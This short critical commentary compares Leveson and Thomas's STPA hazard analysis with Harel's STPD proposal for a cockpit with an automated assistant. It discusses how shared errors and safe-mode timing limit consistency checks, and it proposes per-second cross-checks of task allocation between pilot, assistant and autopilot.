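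Harel is right that nobody can list every dangerous context, and Leveson and Thomas do not claim otherwise. But analysts using STPA can group contexts and merge combinations, so they do not have to examine every state separately. STPD also needs people to define the scenarios and transitions in advance, so one they fail to imagine could still lead to an accident. Harel acknowledges that the approach depends heavily on the quality of those definitions, that keeping components synchronised causes delays, and that the theory still needs formalisation and empirical validation.

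Consistency checks also cannot catch a mistake that everyone shares. If the pilot in the example mishears the crossing point and enters the wrong one, the assistant has the same wrong point as the pilot, so the check passes and the aircraft still descends too late. The safe mode is also a problem, because a descent due in 20 seconds cannot wait for every component to confirm a new scenario, and staying level is dangerous when another aircraft is about to cross at that height.

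The most useful part of the proposal is a check that could be adopted without the rest. The cockpit could treat the allocation of tasks as an explicit variable, compare the records of the assistant, the autopilot and the pilot's display every second, and alert the pilot when they differ. This would catch many mismatches whose causes nobody had foreseen. The designers would still have to decide what the aircraft should do until the pilot responds, and that decision needs its own hazard analysis.
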